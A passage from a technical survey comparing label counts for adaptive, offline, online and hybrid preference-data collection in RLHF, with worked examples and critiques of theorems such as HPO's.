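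The simplest example has d prompts, each with its own feature. The reward gap is ε on one prompt and 1 on the others. The greedy rule labels the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most to exclude zero. It needs about d + 1/ε² labels, up to logarithms, compared with about d/ε² for a rule based on G-optimality. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 labels compared with 10,000, ignoring constants.

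Their theorem compares only these two rules, but no fixed list can do much better than d/ε² when the developer doesn't know which prompt has the small gap. If the list gives some pair far fewer than 1/ε² labels, that pair may be the one with the small gap. This is therefore a true separation between adaptive and fixed collection. It is consistent with the lower bound of Scheid and colleagues because all the gaps are small in the hardest problems for that bound, so no pair is decided early.

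For general features, Zhao and Jun measure the difficulty of a problem by

ρ* = min over designs of [ max over pairs of zᵀH⁻¹z/(reward gap)² ],

where H is the matrix M with each pair weighted by the slope of σ at its gap. Since the gaps are unknown, their algorithm estimates them in rounds. In each round it drops the pairs whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold, halves the threshold and computes a new design for the rest. The main term in the number of labels is ρ* times logarithms. They also prove that any method with the same reliability on all such problems needs on average at least 8s·ρ*·log(1/(2.4δ)) labels, where s is the slope of σ at the largest gap and δ the permitted chance of failure. The factor 8s is about 1.6 when the largest gap is 1, 0.05 when it is 5 and 0.0004 when it is 10, so the two bounds are close only for moderate gaps. The algorithm also needs a warm-up phase whose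 cost grows as d²/s.

After its last adaptive round, the algorithm has annotators relabel the pairs from all the rounds, and it fits the final reward only to the new labels. It does this because Zhao and Jun's confidence bound holds only if the labels it is applied to did not influence the choice of pairs. Even this adaptive method therefore fixes its list of pairs before collecting the labels it uses for the final reward.

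The saving also depends on requiring every prediction to be correct. In the example with 100 prompts, a wrong answer on the close pair loses 0.1 in reward on one prompt, or 0.001 on average. A fixed list with 29 labels per pair, 2,900 in all, already gives a majority vote an average loss of about 0.004. If the goal is average reward, the pairs that need the most labels to decide matter least.

### Choosing what to label from a fixed pool

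A learner can adapt its questions without generating any new behaviour. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a fixed pool of unlabelled trajectories from simulated robots and allows only ten comparisons per task. The method trains several reward models on the answers so far and a value function for each. It then requests the comparison for which two of the value functions differ most in their estimates of how much better one trajectory is than the other. After the last answer, it trains a policy on the whole pool and discounts future reward more heavily where the value estimates differ, which acts as a form of pessimism.

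OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, compared with 57.0 for the best of four other methods. Another test, on seven tasks, kept the discounting the same and changed only how the method chose its comparisons.

| How the method chose its ten comparisons | Average score on seven tasks |
|---|---|
| At random | 58.1 |
| Where the reward models disagreed most | 56.8 |
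| Where the value functions disagreed most (OPRIDE) | 83.5 |

Choosing pairs by disagreement between reward models is also adaptive, but it did no better than choosing at random. Yang and colleagues attribute this to using comparisons on parts of the task that don't affect the best policy. About two thirds of OPRIDE's lead over random choice came from two of the seven tasks. The test did not include a list of pairs designed in advance, so we can't tell from it how much of the lead required adapting.

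Yang and colleagues also prove a bound for a different version of the algorithm, which draws new trajectories from selected policies instead of choosing them from the pool. The shortfall is at most on the order of the sum of two errors. The first shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons. The second is proportional to the square root of a coverage coefficient and shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the size of the pool. Choosing better comparisons reduces only the first error. If the pool contains nothing like the best behaviour, the coverage coefficient can be infinite, and then no choice of comparisons makes the bound finite.

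## Whether combining old and new comparisons beats either alone

Developers usually have some comparisons already and can pay for more. For Llama 2, its 2023 language model, Meta started with about 1.5 million open-source comparisons, kept them in the training mix throughout, and added about 1.4 million new ones. The old comparisons are useful in such a project if they reduce how many new ones are needed.

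### A main policy and an exploring one

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, cite the Llama 2 figures and analyse this kind of collection for the KL-regularised objective J, with linear rewards. The learner starts with the old dataset and collects T batches of n new comparisons. In each pair, one response comes from a main policy and the other from an exploring policy, which they call the enhancer. The main policy is the greedy one for all the labels so far. There are two ways to choose the enhancer:

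- If the old data cover the best policy well, the enhancer is simply the reference policy.
- Otherwise, the enhancer is the policy whose reward relative to the main policy is most uncertain. It may move away from the main policy only as long as β times the KL divergence between them does not exceed that uncertainty.

With the second option, the learner comes within ε of the best J after about κ²d²/ε² new comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and κ is the slope factor from the earlier sections. This bound holds whatever the old dataset contains, even if it is empty, so it shows no benefit from old data.

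The hybrid bound belongs to the first option. After about d·log d batches, one of the main policies satisfies, up to constants and logarithms,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ κ·√(d/n) + κ·√d·‖S^(−1/2)(φ̄* − φ̄_ref)‖,

where φ̄* and φ̄_ref are the average features of π* and the reference policy. S resembles the matrix Σ of the earlier sections but is a sum over pairs instead of an average, so it grows as labels accumulate. It includes the old pairs and the new ones collected so far.

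To turn this into a rate, Xiong and colleagues assume partial coverage, meaning that the old comparisons must cover the direction φ̄* − φ̄_ref but need not cover any other. When the old and new datasets each contain about N pairs, this requires roughly that the norm above, computed from the old pairs alone, is at most C/√N for some constant C.

This bound does not prove that new data help. Reducing its first term to ε takes κ²d/ε² comparisons per batch, and over d·log d batches the total is the same as for the learner with no old data. When computed from the old pairs alone, the second term equals the loss of a pessimistic offline learner on the same dataset. If the old data make that term small, the developer could have trained on them without collecting new comparisons.

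Xiong and colleagues raise this question. They argue that the main policy approaches π* during training, so pairs of its responses with reference responses capture the difference that matters, between π* and the reference policy, and S should grow fastest in that direction. They call this a qualitative analysis and expect it to hold for "many average instances". The rate they derive from partial coverage does not use the new pairs in S.

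One experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model, with a larger reward model as the annotator. The offline dataset had 77,000 comparisons. The hybrid version started with 25,000 of these and could request 52,000 new ones, for the same total. Online exploration reportedly improved the model, which supports the qualitative argument for that task.

### How HPO mixes old pairs into each step

In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried to prove the gain that Xiong and colleagues argue for informally. Their algorithm, HPO (not to be confused with HyPO), extends XPO, the optimistic version of online DPO, by adding old comparisons to its loss. In round t, HPO works as follows.

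1. The learner draws a prompt, one response from the current policy and one from a sampling policy built from the earlier policies. An annotator labels the pair.
2. The learner draws m pairs at random from the old dataset, with replacement, and combines them with all the new pairs so far.
3. It draws t + m unlabelled responses ỹ from the sampling policy.
4. It fits the next policy by minimising

DPO loss, summed over the new pairs and the m old pairs + α · Σ log π(ỹ).

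The last term is XPO's optimistic term, computed on responses from the sampling policy. With m = 0, the algorithm does not use the old data and is the same as XPO. When m is very large, the old pairs dominate the fit, which can suppress exploration.

For T rounds in total, Bose and colleagues set the exploration coefficient to

α = c · β/((V + R)·e^(2R)) · √( log(|Π|T/δ)·log T / ((T + m)·SEC) ),

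where c is a constant, and R (the range of the rewards), V and |Π| are the same quantities as in XPO's guarantee. If nothing else changes, α shrinks as 1/√(T + m), so the learner explores less when it mixes in more old data. SEC also depends on the old data, however, and it falls as they improve, which pushes α back up.

The sequential exploration coefficient (SEC) is the largest sum of per-round ratios that any sequence of T policies can produce. Each round's numerator is the square of the average error in the reward difference that the current policy implies for its own new pairs. The denominator is the total squared error on all earlier pairs, or V² if that is larger. SEC is large when policies that fit the earlier pairs can still be badly wrong about the next one. Old pairs reduce SEC by adding to the denominators.

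Theorem 1 assumes that Π contains π*. It says that the shortfall in J is at most of order

(V + R)·e^(2R) · √( (1 + m/T)·SEC·log(|Π|T/δ)·log T / T ).

A larger m therefore tightens the bound by reducing SEC but loosens it by increasing the factor 1 + m/T. The theorem holds whatever the quality of the old dataset. If the dataset is useless, SEC stays at its online value, and choosing m = T increases the bound by only a factor of √2.

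### Counting the directions that old data barely cover

With linear rewards and no old data, SEC and log|Π| are both of order d, up to logarithmic factors. The shortfall is then of order d/√T, so reducing it to ε takes about d²/ε² comparisons.

Bose and colleagues measure what old data add by d_hyb, which they define using the covariance matrix of the feature differences in the old pairs. Of the matrix's d principal directions, d_hyb counts those in which the variance is at most of order 1/T, meaning the compared responses hardly ever differed. For example, if responses vary only in length and politeness, and the old pairs often differ in politeness but never in length, then d = 2 and d_hyb = 1.

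Theorem 4 says that with m of order T the shortfall is at most of order

R·e^(2R)·√(d·d_hyb/T),

up to logarithms. Leaving out the factor in front, d = 100, d_hyb = 10 and an error of 0.1 give 100·10/0.01 = 100,000 new comparisons. Without old data, the same calculation gives 100²/0.01 = 1,000,000.

Old comparisons can help even when both responses are poor. For example, they can show how much people value politeness, which the learner can use to judge better responses later.

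Theorems 2 and 3 give lower bounds on the error of offline and online methods alone, which a combined method would have to beat. For every offline method there is a problem on which its shortfall after n ≥ d² comparisons is at least of order d/√n. The same holds for every online method after T comparisons, with T in place of n. The proofs start from known lower bounds for learning from noisy numerical rewards. If two rewards carry independent Gumbel noise, the probability that the first is higher is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. Two noisy rewards can therefore simulate one comparison, so a method that uses n comparisons can do no better than the best method that uses 2n noisy rewards.

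Since √(d·d_hyb) is less than d whenever d_hyb is less than d, Bose and colleagues conclude that HPO beats both lower bounds and is provably better than purely offline and purely online learning.

### Whether HPO beats both lower bounds

The proof of Theorem 4 has a gap. It bounds SEC by a sum over the d directions in which direction i contributes

2·log(1 + 4T/(m·λ_i)),

where λ_i is the variance along that direction plus a small constant, V²/m. Bose and colleagues set m to order T and keep only the d_hyb directions where λ_i is tiny. But the other directions do not drop out. Feature vectors have length at most 1, so the variance is never above 4, and each direction contributes at least about 2·log(1 + T/m). Theorem 1 multiplies the sum by 1 + m/T, and (1 + m/T)·log(1 + T/m) is greater than 1 for every m. The product is therefore at least about 2d, however well the old data cover most directions,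 and the bound returns to order d²/ε².

The stated formula also fails when the old pairs test every direction a little. In that case, d_hyb is 0 once T is large enough, so the formula gives an error of exactly zero, which is impossible with noisy labels.

The idea behind the theorem is still sound, and a tighter calculation seems to recover most of it when the learner mixes in many times more old pairs than new ones. One of the log T factors in Theorem 1 then shrinks to about T/m, which cancels the growth of 1 + m/T. The well-covered directions also contribute less and less to SEC. The developer would need that many independent old labels, because redrawing the same pair adds no information.

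Even if Theorem 4 holds as stated, it does not prove that HPO beats both alternatives on the same problem. Each lower bound applies to the hardest problem for a given method, while the upper bound applies to a particular dataset. An offline learner may easily solve the problems for which d_hyb is small. The objectives also differ, because the lower-bound proofs set β to 0, which means plain expected reward, while the upper bound holds for every β. Earlier sections gave methods that need only about 1/ε comparisons for a fixed β, so d²/ε² is not a lower bound in that case.

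The factor e^(2R) also multiplies the error, so the number of comparisons grows by its square, e^(4R), as in XPO's bound. When R = 1, that is a factor of about 55, which raises the 100,000 comparisons in the example to about 5.5 million, well above the lower bound of 1,000,000 that the figure was supposed to improve on. With R = 1, d_hyb would have to be below about d/55 for HPO's bound to be lower, even if all the other constants were equal.

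Bose and colleagues refer to matching lower bounds in their abstract, but both bounds are for learners with only one kind of data. Their paper has no lower bound on the number of new comparisons a hybrid learner must collect for a given d_hyb, so another hybrid method might need far fewer than HPO.

The algorithm also returns whichever of its T policies has the highest true J, which the learner cannot observe. An easy fix is to return a policy that picks one of the T policies at random for each response. Because J is concave in the policy, this mixture is at least as good as the average of the T policies, and the proof already bounds the average shortfall over the rounds. The developer could also collect additional labels to compare the policies.

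### What a matched example needs

A proof that hybrid collection beats both offline and online collection would have to compare all three learners under the same rewards, with the offline and hybrid learners using the same old dataset. The dataset has to lack some information needed to learn the best policy, or the offline learner would succeed. It also has to contain a lot of information that the online learner would have to collect.

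A simple example satisfies these conditions. There are 100 prompts with two responses each, and every prompt has its own feature. On each prompt one response is better by 1, but the learner does not know which. The old dataset has 29 comparisons on each of 90 prompts and none on the other 10, so d = 100 and d_hyb = 10.

| Learner | New comparisons | Average loss per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | 0 | about 0.05 |
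| Online, without the old data | 290 | at least 0.14 |
| Online, without the old data | about 1,200 | about 0.004 |
| Hybrid | 290 | about 0.004 |

The offline learner has to guess on the 10 prompts missing from its data, while the hybrid learner collects 29 comparisons on each of them. The hybrid learner needs about a quarter as many new comparisons as the online learner here, even though the online figures assume the most efficient strategy possible, which stops testing a prompt as soon as one response is far enough ahead. If the hybrid learner also stops early, it needs about a tenth as many as the online learner.

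HPO would not achieve this saving, because it labels a pair for every prompt it draws, and 90% of its new labels would go to prompts that the old data have already settled. A hybrid learner needs to be able to skip those prompts.

Combining old and new comparisons also reduces only the number of new labels needed, which saves money because the developer has already paid for the old ones. The hybrid learner used 2,900 comparisons in total, more than the online learner. If the old pairs were chosen without any information about the right answers, an online learner could collect the same pairs itself, so the online lower bound applies to old and new labels together. In the earlier example with d = 100, a hybrid learner facing the hardest online problem could manage with 100,000 new comparisons only if it already had about 900,000 old ones, ignoring constants.

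### The simulation

Bose and colleagues tested HPO on an artificial problem with a known reward, using a setup like the one Cen, Mei and colleagues used for VPO. Each prompt is a random point in the plane, there are 500 possible responses, and a fixed neural network turns each prompt and response into 100 features. The reward is linear in these features, and the policies are softmax functions of them. The old dataset contains 500 pairs of responses from the reference policy, and HPO mixes 500 old pairs into each step.

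The experiment compared HPO with offline DPO and offline VPO, which used the old data, and with online DPO and online VPO, which started without it. To make the comparison fair, HPO's total included its 500 old pairs. At 750 comparisons, for instance, HPO had collected 250 new ones and the online methods 750. HPO's regret, counted after the first 500 comparisons, grew much more slowly than the online methods' regret. At the same total, its policy was also closer to optimal than any other method's, although the two offline methods did poorly with the same 500 pairs.

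The theory gives no reason to expect this advantage when old labels count in full. The advantage may depend on how the methods were trained. Each HPO update used hundreds of pairs from the start, whereas the online methods began with a handful, and every online or hybrid update lasted only 20 optimisation steps. The comparison also leaves out the obvious alternative of training DPO on the old pairs and then continuing online from that policy, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from HPO's way of mixing the data and how much from having any starting data.

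### When the old policy already covers the best one

An earlier result from ordinary reinforcement learning seems to rule out hybrid gains. In *Policy Finetuning*, Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021) study a learner that receives numerical rewards and knows a reference policy. In each episode, it can follow the reference policy or try something else. There are S states, A actions and H steps, and the reference policy covers the best policy with single-policy coefficient C*. The goal is to come within ε of the highest expected reward.

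If the learner only follows the reference policy and then applies a pessimistic offline method, it needs about H³·S·C*/ε² episodes. If it ignores the reference policy and explores from scratch, it needs about H³·S·A/ε². Both counts leave out logarithms and hold for small ε. Xie and colleagues prove that every method, including any mixture of the two, needs at least of order

H³·S·min(C*, A)/ε²

episodes on some problem. In the worst case, then, a developer who knows whether C* is below A can pick the better of the two simple methods, and no combination improves on it by more than a constant or logarithmic factor.

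The proof combines about H·S separate problems, in each of which the learner has to find the best of A actions. The best action is always among the first K, where K is the smaller of C* and A. The reference policy chooses evenly among those K. Knowing the reference policy therefore lets the learner ignore the other A − K actions, but it still has to try each of the K often enough to find the best. Following the reference policy already does this, so exploration doesn't help.

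The same idea works for comparisons. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible responses and the reference policy chooses evenly among 10 of them, one of which is better than the rest by a small amount ε. Any learner has to compare each of the 10 about 1/ε² times. A fixed dataset of about 10/ε² pairs from the reference policy is enough, up to a logarithmic factor, while an online learner that has no information about the reference policy needs about 100/ε².

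This result is consistent with the benefit of hybrid collection in the example with 100 prompts, where C* is infinite because the old data miss the best response on 10 prompts. The counts also differ, because Xie and colleagues include every episode that the learner plays with the reference policy, whereas Bose and colleagues leave out the old comparisons. The lower bound does not imply that new data are useless under good coverage, since purely online learning is one of the two methods compared and does better whenever C* is larger than A.

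### Gains when coverage is uneven

Xie and colleagues suggest that the offline method is already so good under single-policy coverage that it leaves no room for improvement. They therefore also consider a reference policy that covers the best policy only for the first h steps and may be poor afterwards. Their hybrid algorithm, HOOVI, has two stages. In the first, the learner follows the reference policy for h steps, then explores optimistically to learn the remaining steps. In the second, it collects more data with the reference policy and learns the first h steps pessimistically.

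HOOVI needs about

(H²·h·S·C + (H − h)³·S·A·C²)/ε²

episodes for small ε, where C is the coverage coefficient for the first h steps. With 20 steps, 18 of them covered, 50 actions and C = 2, this is 16,000 in units of S/ε², compared with 400,000 for exploring from scratch. An offline learner could collect data by acting at random in the last two steps, but its coverage coefficient could then reach the order of 50² = 2,500, which would raise its count to about 20 million. Both parts of the combination help here, since the reference policy handles the long opening and exploration only has to deal with the short ending.

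The gap in the old data need not come at the end. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, define a partial coverage coefficient C*(σ) that ignores a fraction σ of the best policy's visits, chosen to make the coverage of the rest as good as possible. Setting σ to 0 gives back ordinary single-policy coverage. Their method succeeds if, for some σ,

- old and new episodes together number at least about H³·S·C*(σ)/ε², and
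- new episodes number at least about H³·S·A·min(Hσ, 1)/ε².

The new data therefore only need to cover what the old data miss. Suppose there are 10 steps and 100 actions, and the old data cover the best policy with a coefficient of 2, except for one visit in a thousand.

| Data | Episodes needed, in units of S/ε² |
|---|---|
| Old only, if the missing part never appears | no finite number |
| New only | 100,000 |
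| Old and new | 2,000, of which at least 1,000 new |

The learner cannot ignore the missing part. The best policy enters it in up to 1% of episodes, and an episode can earn a reward of 10, so ignoring it could lower the average reward per episode by 0.1.

In this case the hybrid learner needs fewer episodes in total, even counting the old ones. An online learner could not have collected the old data itself, because they come from a policy that mostly goes where the best policy goes. The old data therefore show the learner where to explore as well as what is there. Li and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why their theorem is consistent with the lower bound of Xie and colleagues. They say that partial coverage gives a problem extra structure, except in the worst case.

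The algorithm first estimates which situations each policy reaches and which ones the old data contain. It then collects new episodes with two policies, one that imitates the old dataset and one that visits situations the dataset misses. Finally, it runs a pessimistic offline method on all the data. The algorithm does not need σ as an input. It uses the rewards only in the last stage, so this gain comes from choosing better data rather than from adapting to feedback about which behaviour is good.

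The theorem applies only to very large datasets, because one step of the proof requires at least on the order of H¹⁸·S¹⁴·A¹⁴ new episodes, whatever ε is. With 10 steps, 10 states and 10 actions, that is 10⁴⁶ episodes.

Li and colleagues treat every state and action separately. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Breaks Sample Size Barriers in Linear MDPs* (Tan, Fan and Wei, 2024) extends hybrid gains to problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. It gives one algorithm with an error bound that is never worse than the best possible offline rate and can be better, and another with a regret bound that is never worse than the best possible online rate and can also be better. Both guarantees hold whatever policy produced the old data, so neither algorithm needs single-policy coverage.

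The theorems of Xie, Li and Tan are about numerical rewards, while those of Xiong and Bose are about comparisons. Noisy rewards can be used to simulate comparisons, so lower bounds for noisy rewards carry over to comparisons, but upper bounds do not. A hybrid learner that uses comparisons must also cover differences between responses, as well as the responses themselves. However, much of the data in the reward-based theorems is used to learn where each action leads. A language model's developer needs no labels for this, because the next state is just the text so far plus one token.

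## How many new comparisons close the gap

When a developer samples a fixed dataset from the reference policy, the number of labels needed is roughly a coverage coefficient multiplied by a term that grows as the target error shrinks. If the developer also collects a second batch of labels, on responses from a better model, the total needed can be roughly the sum of those two quantities instead of their product.

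### Two batches

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves this for the KL-regularised objective J. Its method has two stages.

1. The reference policy writes m pairs of responses and annotators label them. The learner fits a reward by maximum likelihood and computes the policy that is optimal for it.
2. That policy writes n new pairs and annotators label those too. The learner refits the reward to all m + n labels and outputs the policy that is optimal for the new fit.

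The learner is greedy in both stages. Up to constants, it comes within ε of the best J if

m = e^B·D²·log N/β² and n = e^B·log N/(β·ε),

where N measures the size of the reward class and rewards lie between 0 and B. To compute D², take two candidate reward functions and one response. Subtract a constant for the prompt from their disagreement, square what remains, and divide by the average variance of the disagreement over the reference policy's responses. D² is the largest such ratio over all responses. (The D² in the offline analysis by Zhao, Ji and colleagues averages over the responses of π* instead.)

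If there is one prompt with two responses, and the reference policy produces one of them with probability p, then D² is 1/(4p(1 − p)). This is about 250 when p = 0.001. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the formulas give 25,000 pairs in the first stage and 1,000 in the second, leaving out the factors e^B and log N. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises the second number to 10,000 and leaves the first unchanged.

The number of labels needed in the first stage does not depend on ε, because that stage only has to produce a policy that covers π*. An error of β in the estimated reward changes the term exp(r̂/β) in the learner's policy by a factor of e. If both fitted rewards are within β of the true reward on every response, up to a constant for each prompt, then the first-stage policy covers the final policy, π* and every policy between them with a density ratio of at most e⁴, or about 55. Estimating the reward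 to within β takes on the order of D²/β² labels.

As in the offline analysis, the shortfall in J is then at most 1/β times the average squared reward error under one of the policies in between. This error is at most 55 times the average squared error on second-stage responses, which is of order log N/n. The learner keeps the first-stage labels in the final fit because they limit the error on responses that are rare in the second stage.

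### The same example with the constants

We can calculate the constants for the two-response example. The reference policy gives response C once in 1,000 times and A otherwise, and C's reward is higher by 0.69. At β = 0.1, π* gives each response half the time. From k labels that compare C with A, the learner can estimate the reward gap with a mean squared error of about 4.5/k, which leads to a shortfall in J of about 5.6/k. Reducing the shortfall to 0.01 therefore takes about 562 such labels. Only 0.2% of the reference policy's pairs compare C with A, so an offline learner needs about 281,000 pairs to get that many.

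A first batch of 56,000 pairs contains about 112 useful labels, which leaves a typical error of 0.2 in the gap, or 0.1 on each response after removing a constant. With that error, the fitted policy answers C either 12% or 88% of the time. In either case, about a fifth of its pairs compare C with A, so the second batch needs about 2,700 pairs.

| Target shortfall in J | One batch from the reference policy | Two batches |
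|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 281,000 | 56,000 + 2,700 |
| 0.001 | 2.8 million | 56,000 + 27,000 |
| 0.0001 | 28 million | 56,000 + 270,000 |

These numbers are for typical errors. To be 95% sure that the first fit is good enough, the developer would need a first batch about four times as large, which would remove most of the saving in the top row. The general formulas also show little benefit from a second batch unless the target ε is well below β, because the offline bound D²·log N/(β·ε) is about the same size as the first stage when ε equals β.

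Zhao and colleagues compare their result with earlier bounds of order C²/ε², where C is the largest density ratio. In this example C is 1,000, so these bounds give 10 billion comparisons for ε = 0.01. Much of the difference between the earlier bounds and the new result comes from a sharper analysis of J. Later work extended that analysis to fixed datasets, so only the rest of the difference comes from new labels.

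### Which part of the count is unavoidable

Zhao, Ye and colleagues also prove a minimax lower bound. For β below ¼ and ε below 1/256, every method, online or offline, needs at least of order

min( log N/(β·ε), log N/ε² )

comparisons on some problem. In their construction for numerical ratings, there are many prompts with two responses each, and on each prompt one response is better by a small amount c. Finding out which takes about 1/c² labels per prompt. If c is below β, the KL penalty keeps π* close to the reference policy, and a wrong guess costs only about c²/β. Setting that cost equal to ε gives 1/(β·ε) labels per prompt. If c is above β, a wrong guess costs about c, which gives 1/ε².

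For ε below β, the first term is smaller, and it matches the second stage except for the factor e^B. No lower bound matches the first stage, so a better method might need fewer than D²/β² labels for that stage. The total therefore matches the lower bound only when the second stage is larger than the first, which requires ε to be below about β/D², or 0.0004 in the example.

The result also depends on how one measures coverage. If the developer knows only the largest density ratio C_KL among policies within a certain KL distance of the reference policy, the guarantee becomes

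e^B·C_KL·log N/(β·ε),

and coverage multiplies the accuracy term again. A finite D² limits the error on every response, whereas C_KL only limits how much an average error can grow when the policy changes. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether a sum is possible under the second condition.

A test of the method used an artificial problem with five responses and a reference policy that chose uniformly among them. With batches of equal size, two-stage sampling left a much smaller shortfall than collecting the same number of labels on responses from the reference policy.

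### Old comparisons followed by new ones

The first batch could be an old dataset, if the reference policy generated its responses. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) instead allows old comparisons of trajectories from any policy, judged by an imperfect rater. Its algorithm, PSPL, starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and transitions and updates it on the old comparisons. In each new episode, PSPL samples two sets of rewards and transitions from the distribution and computes the best policy for each. The rater then compares one trajectory from each policy.

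Their bound is for plain expected reward. To bring the final policy's shortfall down to ε takes about

10·δ₂·S²·A·H³/ε²

new comparisons, up to logarithms, with S states, A actions and H steps. The factor δ₂ falls exponentially with the number of old comparisons. For a nearly perfect rater it is about exp(−N_old/4), so nine more old comparisons would cut the number of new ones tenfold.

This bound cannot hold for every dataset. Suppose the old pairs leave out a response C that may be the best one, as in the earlier two-world example. As the dataset grows, the bound implies that the learner can find the best response with almost no new labels, even though the old labels contain no information about C. The bound does not depend on which responses the old pairs cover, so it needs a coverage condition that the theorem does not state. In simulations, PSPL did improve with more old comparisons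 and with a more competent rater.

### Existing reward models

A developer may have no comparisons for a new task but have reward models for related tasks, or a simple metric such as word overlap with an expert's summary. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner with W such reward models. Each model has a policy that is optimal under it, and Δ is the shortfall in J of the best of these policies. The learner knows neither Δ nor which model is best.

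The TPO algorithm collects a share α of its comparisons with an ordinary online method such as XPO. For each of the others, it draws one response from the reference policy and one from whichever candidate policy has the highest estimated J. The candidates are the W policies and a policy trained offline on all the comparisons so far.

Up to factors that depend on the reward range R, the total shortfall over T comparisons is of order W·√T as long as T is below W²/Δ². The average shortfall is then about W/√T, so reducing it to ε takes about W²/ε² comparisons. XPO alone takes about C_cov/ε², where C_cov is the coverability coefficient. With W = 4, C_cov = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, W²/ε² is 6,400 and C_cov/ε² is 4 million.

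The quality of the old models determines how long this saving lasts. At T = W²/Δ² the average shortfall equals Δ. If the best model has Δ = 0.02, this takes 40,000 comparisons, and if Δ is 0.01, it takes 160,000. The learner only has to find the best of the W models, and that alone cannot make it better than that model.

For large enough T, Huang and colleagues prove a total of order √T, with no dependence on W or C_cov. The proof uses the fact that a policy with nearly the best J must also cover π*. The average density ratio of π* to such a policy is at most about

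1 + exp(2R/β)·(shortfall in J)/β.

With R = 1 and β = 0.1 the exponential is about 485 million, so this inequality guarantees a ratio below 2 only once the shortfall is below about 2×10⁻¹⁰. The √T rate also relies on setting α to exp(−R/β), or about one comparison in 22,000. In the example with Δ = 0.02, the bound then allows the average shortfall to stay near 0.02 until about 10¹⁶ comparisons. A larger α would end this plateau sooner but would reduce the early saving.

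The practical version of TPO replaces the estimated values with win rates. It draws responses from an old model's policy only while that policy seems to beat the current one, and otherwise trains on the current model's own responses.

### Expert demonstrations

Developers often also have demonstrations, which are examples of good behaviour without any comparison. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) analyses a learner that starts with n expert demonstrations and then collects T new comparisons. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, first fits a policy that imitates the expert. It then keeps only the policies whose trajectory distributions are within a radius of order 1/√n of the imitator's. Finally, it collects comparisons between policies in this set, choosing the pairs it is most uncertain about.

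The total shortfall in plain expected reward is at most of order

√(T·log(1 + T/n)) + √(T/(n·γ_min)),

up to logarithms, where γ_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert visits any state and action. For a fixed T, this goes to zero as the number of demonstrations grows.

Imitation alone would also achieve that. Every permitted policy is within order 1/√n of the expert in expected reward, so following any of them gives an average shortfall of that order without any comparisons. The table compares the two for T = 10,000 and γ_min = 0.001, omitting constants and logarithms.

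| Demonstrations n | Average shortfall with 10,000 comparisons | Imitation alone, 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

Comparisons improve the guarantee only if they outnumber the demonstrations, and the improvement is large when they greatly outnumber them. With 1,000 demonstrations and a million comparisons, the first figure is 0.0036, about a ninth of the imitation figure.

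The theorem also assumes that the expert follows the best policy. If the expert does worse, the permitted set may exclude the best policy. The theorem's constants also make the radius so large that, with ten states, four actions and ten steps, the set excludes no policy until there are at least 250,000 demonstrations. In their experiments, Macuglia and colleagues instead tuned the radius. BRIDGE had lower regret than imitation alone or online comparisons alone on two small discrete tasks and two simulated robots. A large radius gave little benefit, and one that was too small could exclude the best policy.

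### Numerical ratings after old comparisons

In another mixed setting, the old data are comparisons and the new data are numerical ratings, so the online budget is counted in ratings. *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2024) is motivated by a model that developers first train on the public's preferences and then adapt to one user's scores. Its algorithm, warmPref-PS, chooses among K responses with linear rewards. It turns the old comparisons into a probability distribution over the reward weights, draws weights from it in each round, and shows the user the response with the highest reward under those weights.

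The analysis shortlists every response that won at least one old comparison or never appeared in one. If the shortlist has s responses and almost certainly contains the best one, the total shortfall over T ratings is of order √(T·s·log s), plus smaller terms. With T = 1,000 and K = 10, the main term is about 150 when all ten responses are on the shortlist and about 37 when only two are. If only one response is shortlisted, the bound grows with T only through logarithmic factors.

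More old comparisons reduce the chance that the shortlist lacks the best response. If the ten responses are equally common, the chance that the best one never appears is 1.5% in 20 comparisons and 0.003% in 50. But more comparisons do not necessarily shorten the list, because a careless rater will eventually prefer almost every response at least once. The list's length depends mainly on how consistently the rater picks the better response. Agnihotri and colleagues measure this consistency by a number b that multiplies reward differences in the Bradley–Terry formula. With K = 10 and T = 100, their bound on the length falls below ten only when b is above about 25 and approaches one when b is above about 90.

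The simulations used these values of K and T with b = 10, so the theorem predicts no shortening. Old comparisons still helped, and with b = 5, just five of them reduced the total shortfall by 25 to 50%.

### Counting rounds as well as labels

Annotators can label thousands of pairs at once, but each round of collection requires retraining the model, generating responses and waiting for the labels. Suppose a label costs 1 dollar and each round adds 1,000 dollars. The two-batch plan for a shortfall of 0.01 uses about 59,000 labels and costs about 61,000 dollars. A method that needs only 10,000 labels but retrains after every one costs about 10 million dollars. If that method could achieve the same result by collecting its labels in 100 batches of 100, it would cost 110,000 dollars, still more than the two-batch plan.

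The theorems require very different numbers of rounds of data collection. Two-stage sampling needs two, as does Kim and colleagues' mixture of designed and on-policy pairs. Their on-policy DPO needs about four in the earlier example. Xiong and colleagues' method needs about d·log d batches for d features, or 23 when d is ten. Zhao and colleagues note that such a hybrid method needs on the order of A rounds when there are A unrelated responses. XPO, HPO, TPO, BRIDGE and PSPL all choose a new policy or pair after each label, at least in theory. In the PSPL paper, Agnihotri and colleagues call querying people this way infeasible in practice, because developers usually collect preferences in fixed batches.

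The final table leaves out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the range of the rewards. The error ε is a shortfall in J unless the second column gives another measure, so some rows cannot be compared directly. If β does not appear in a row, the bound has no separate term for it.

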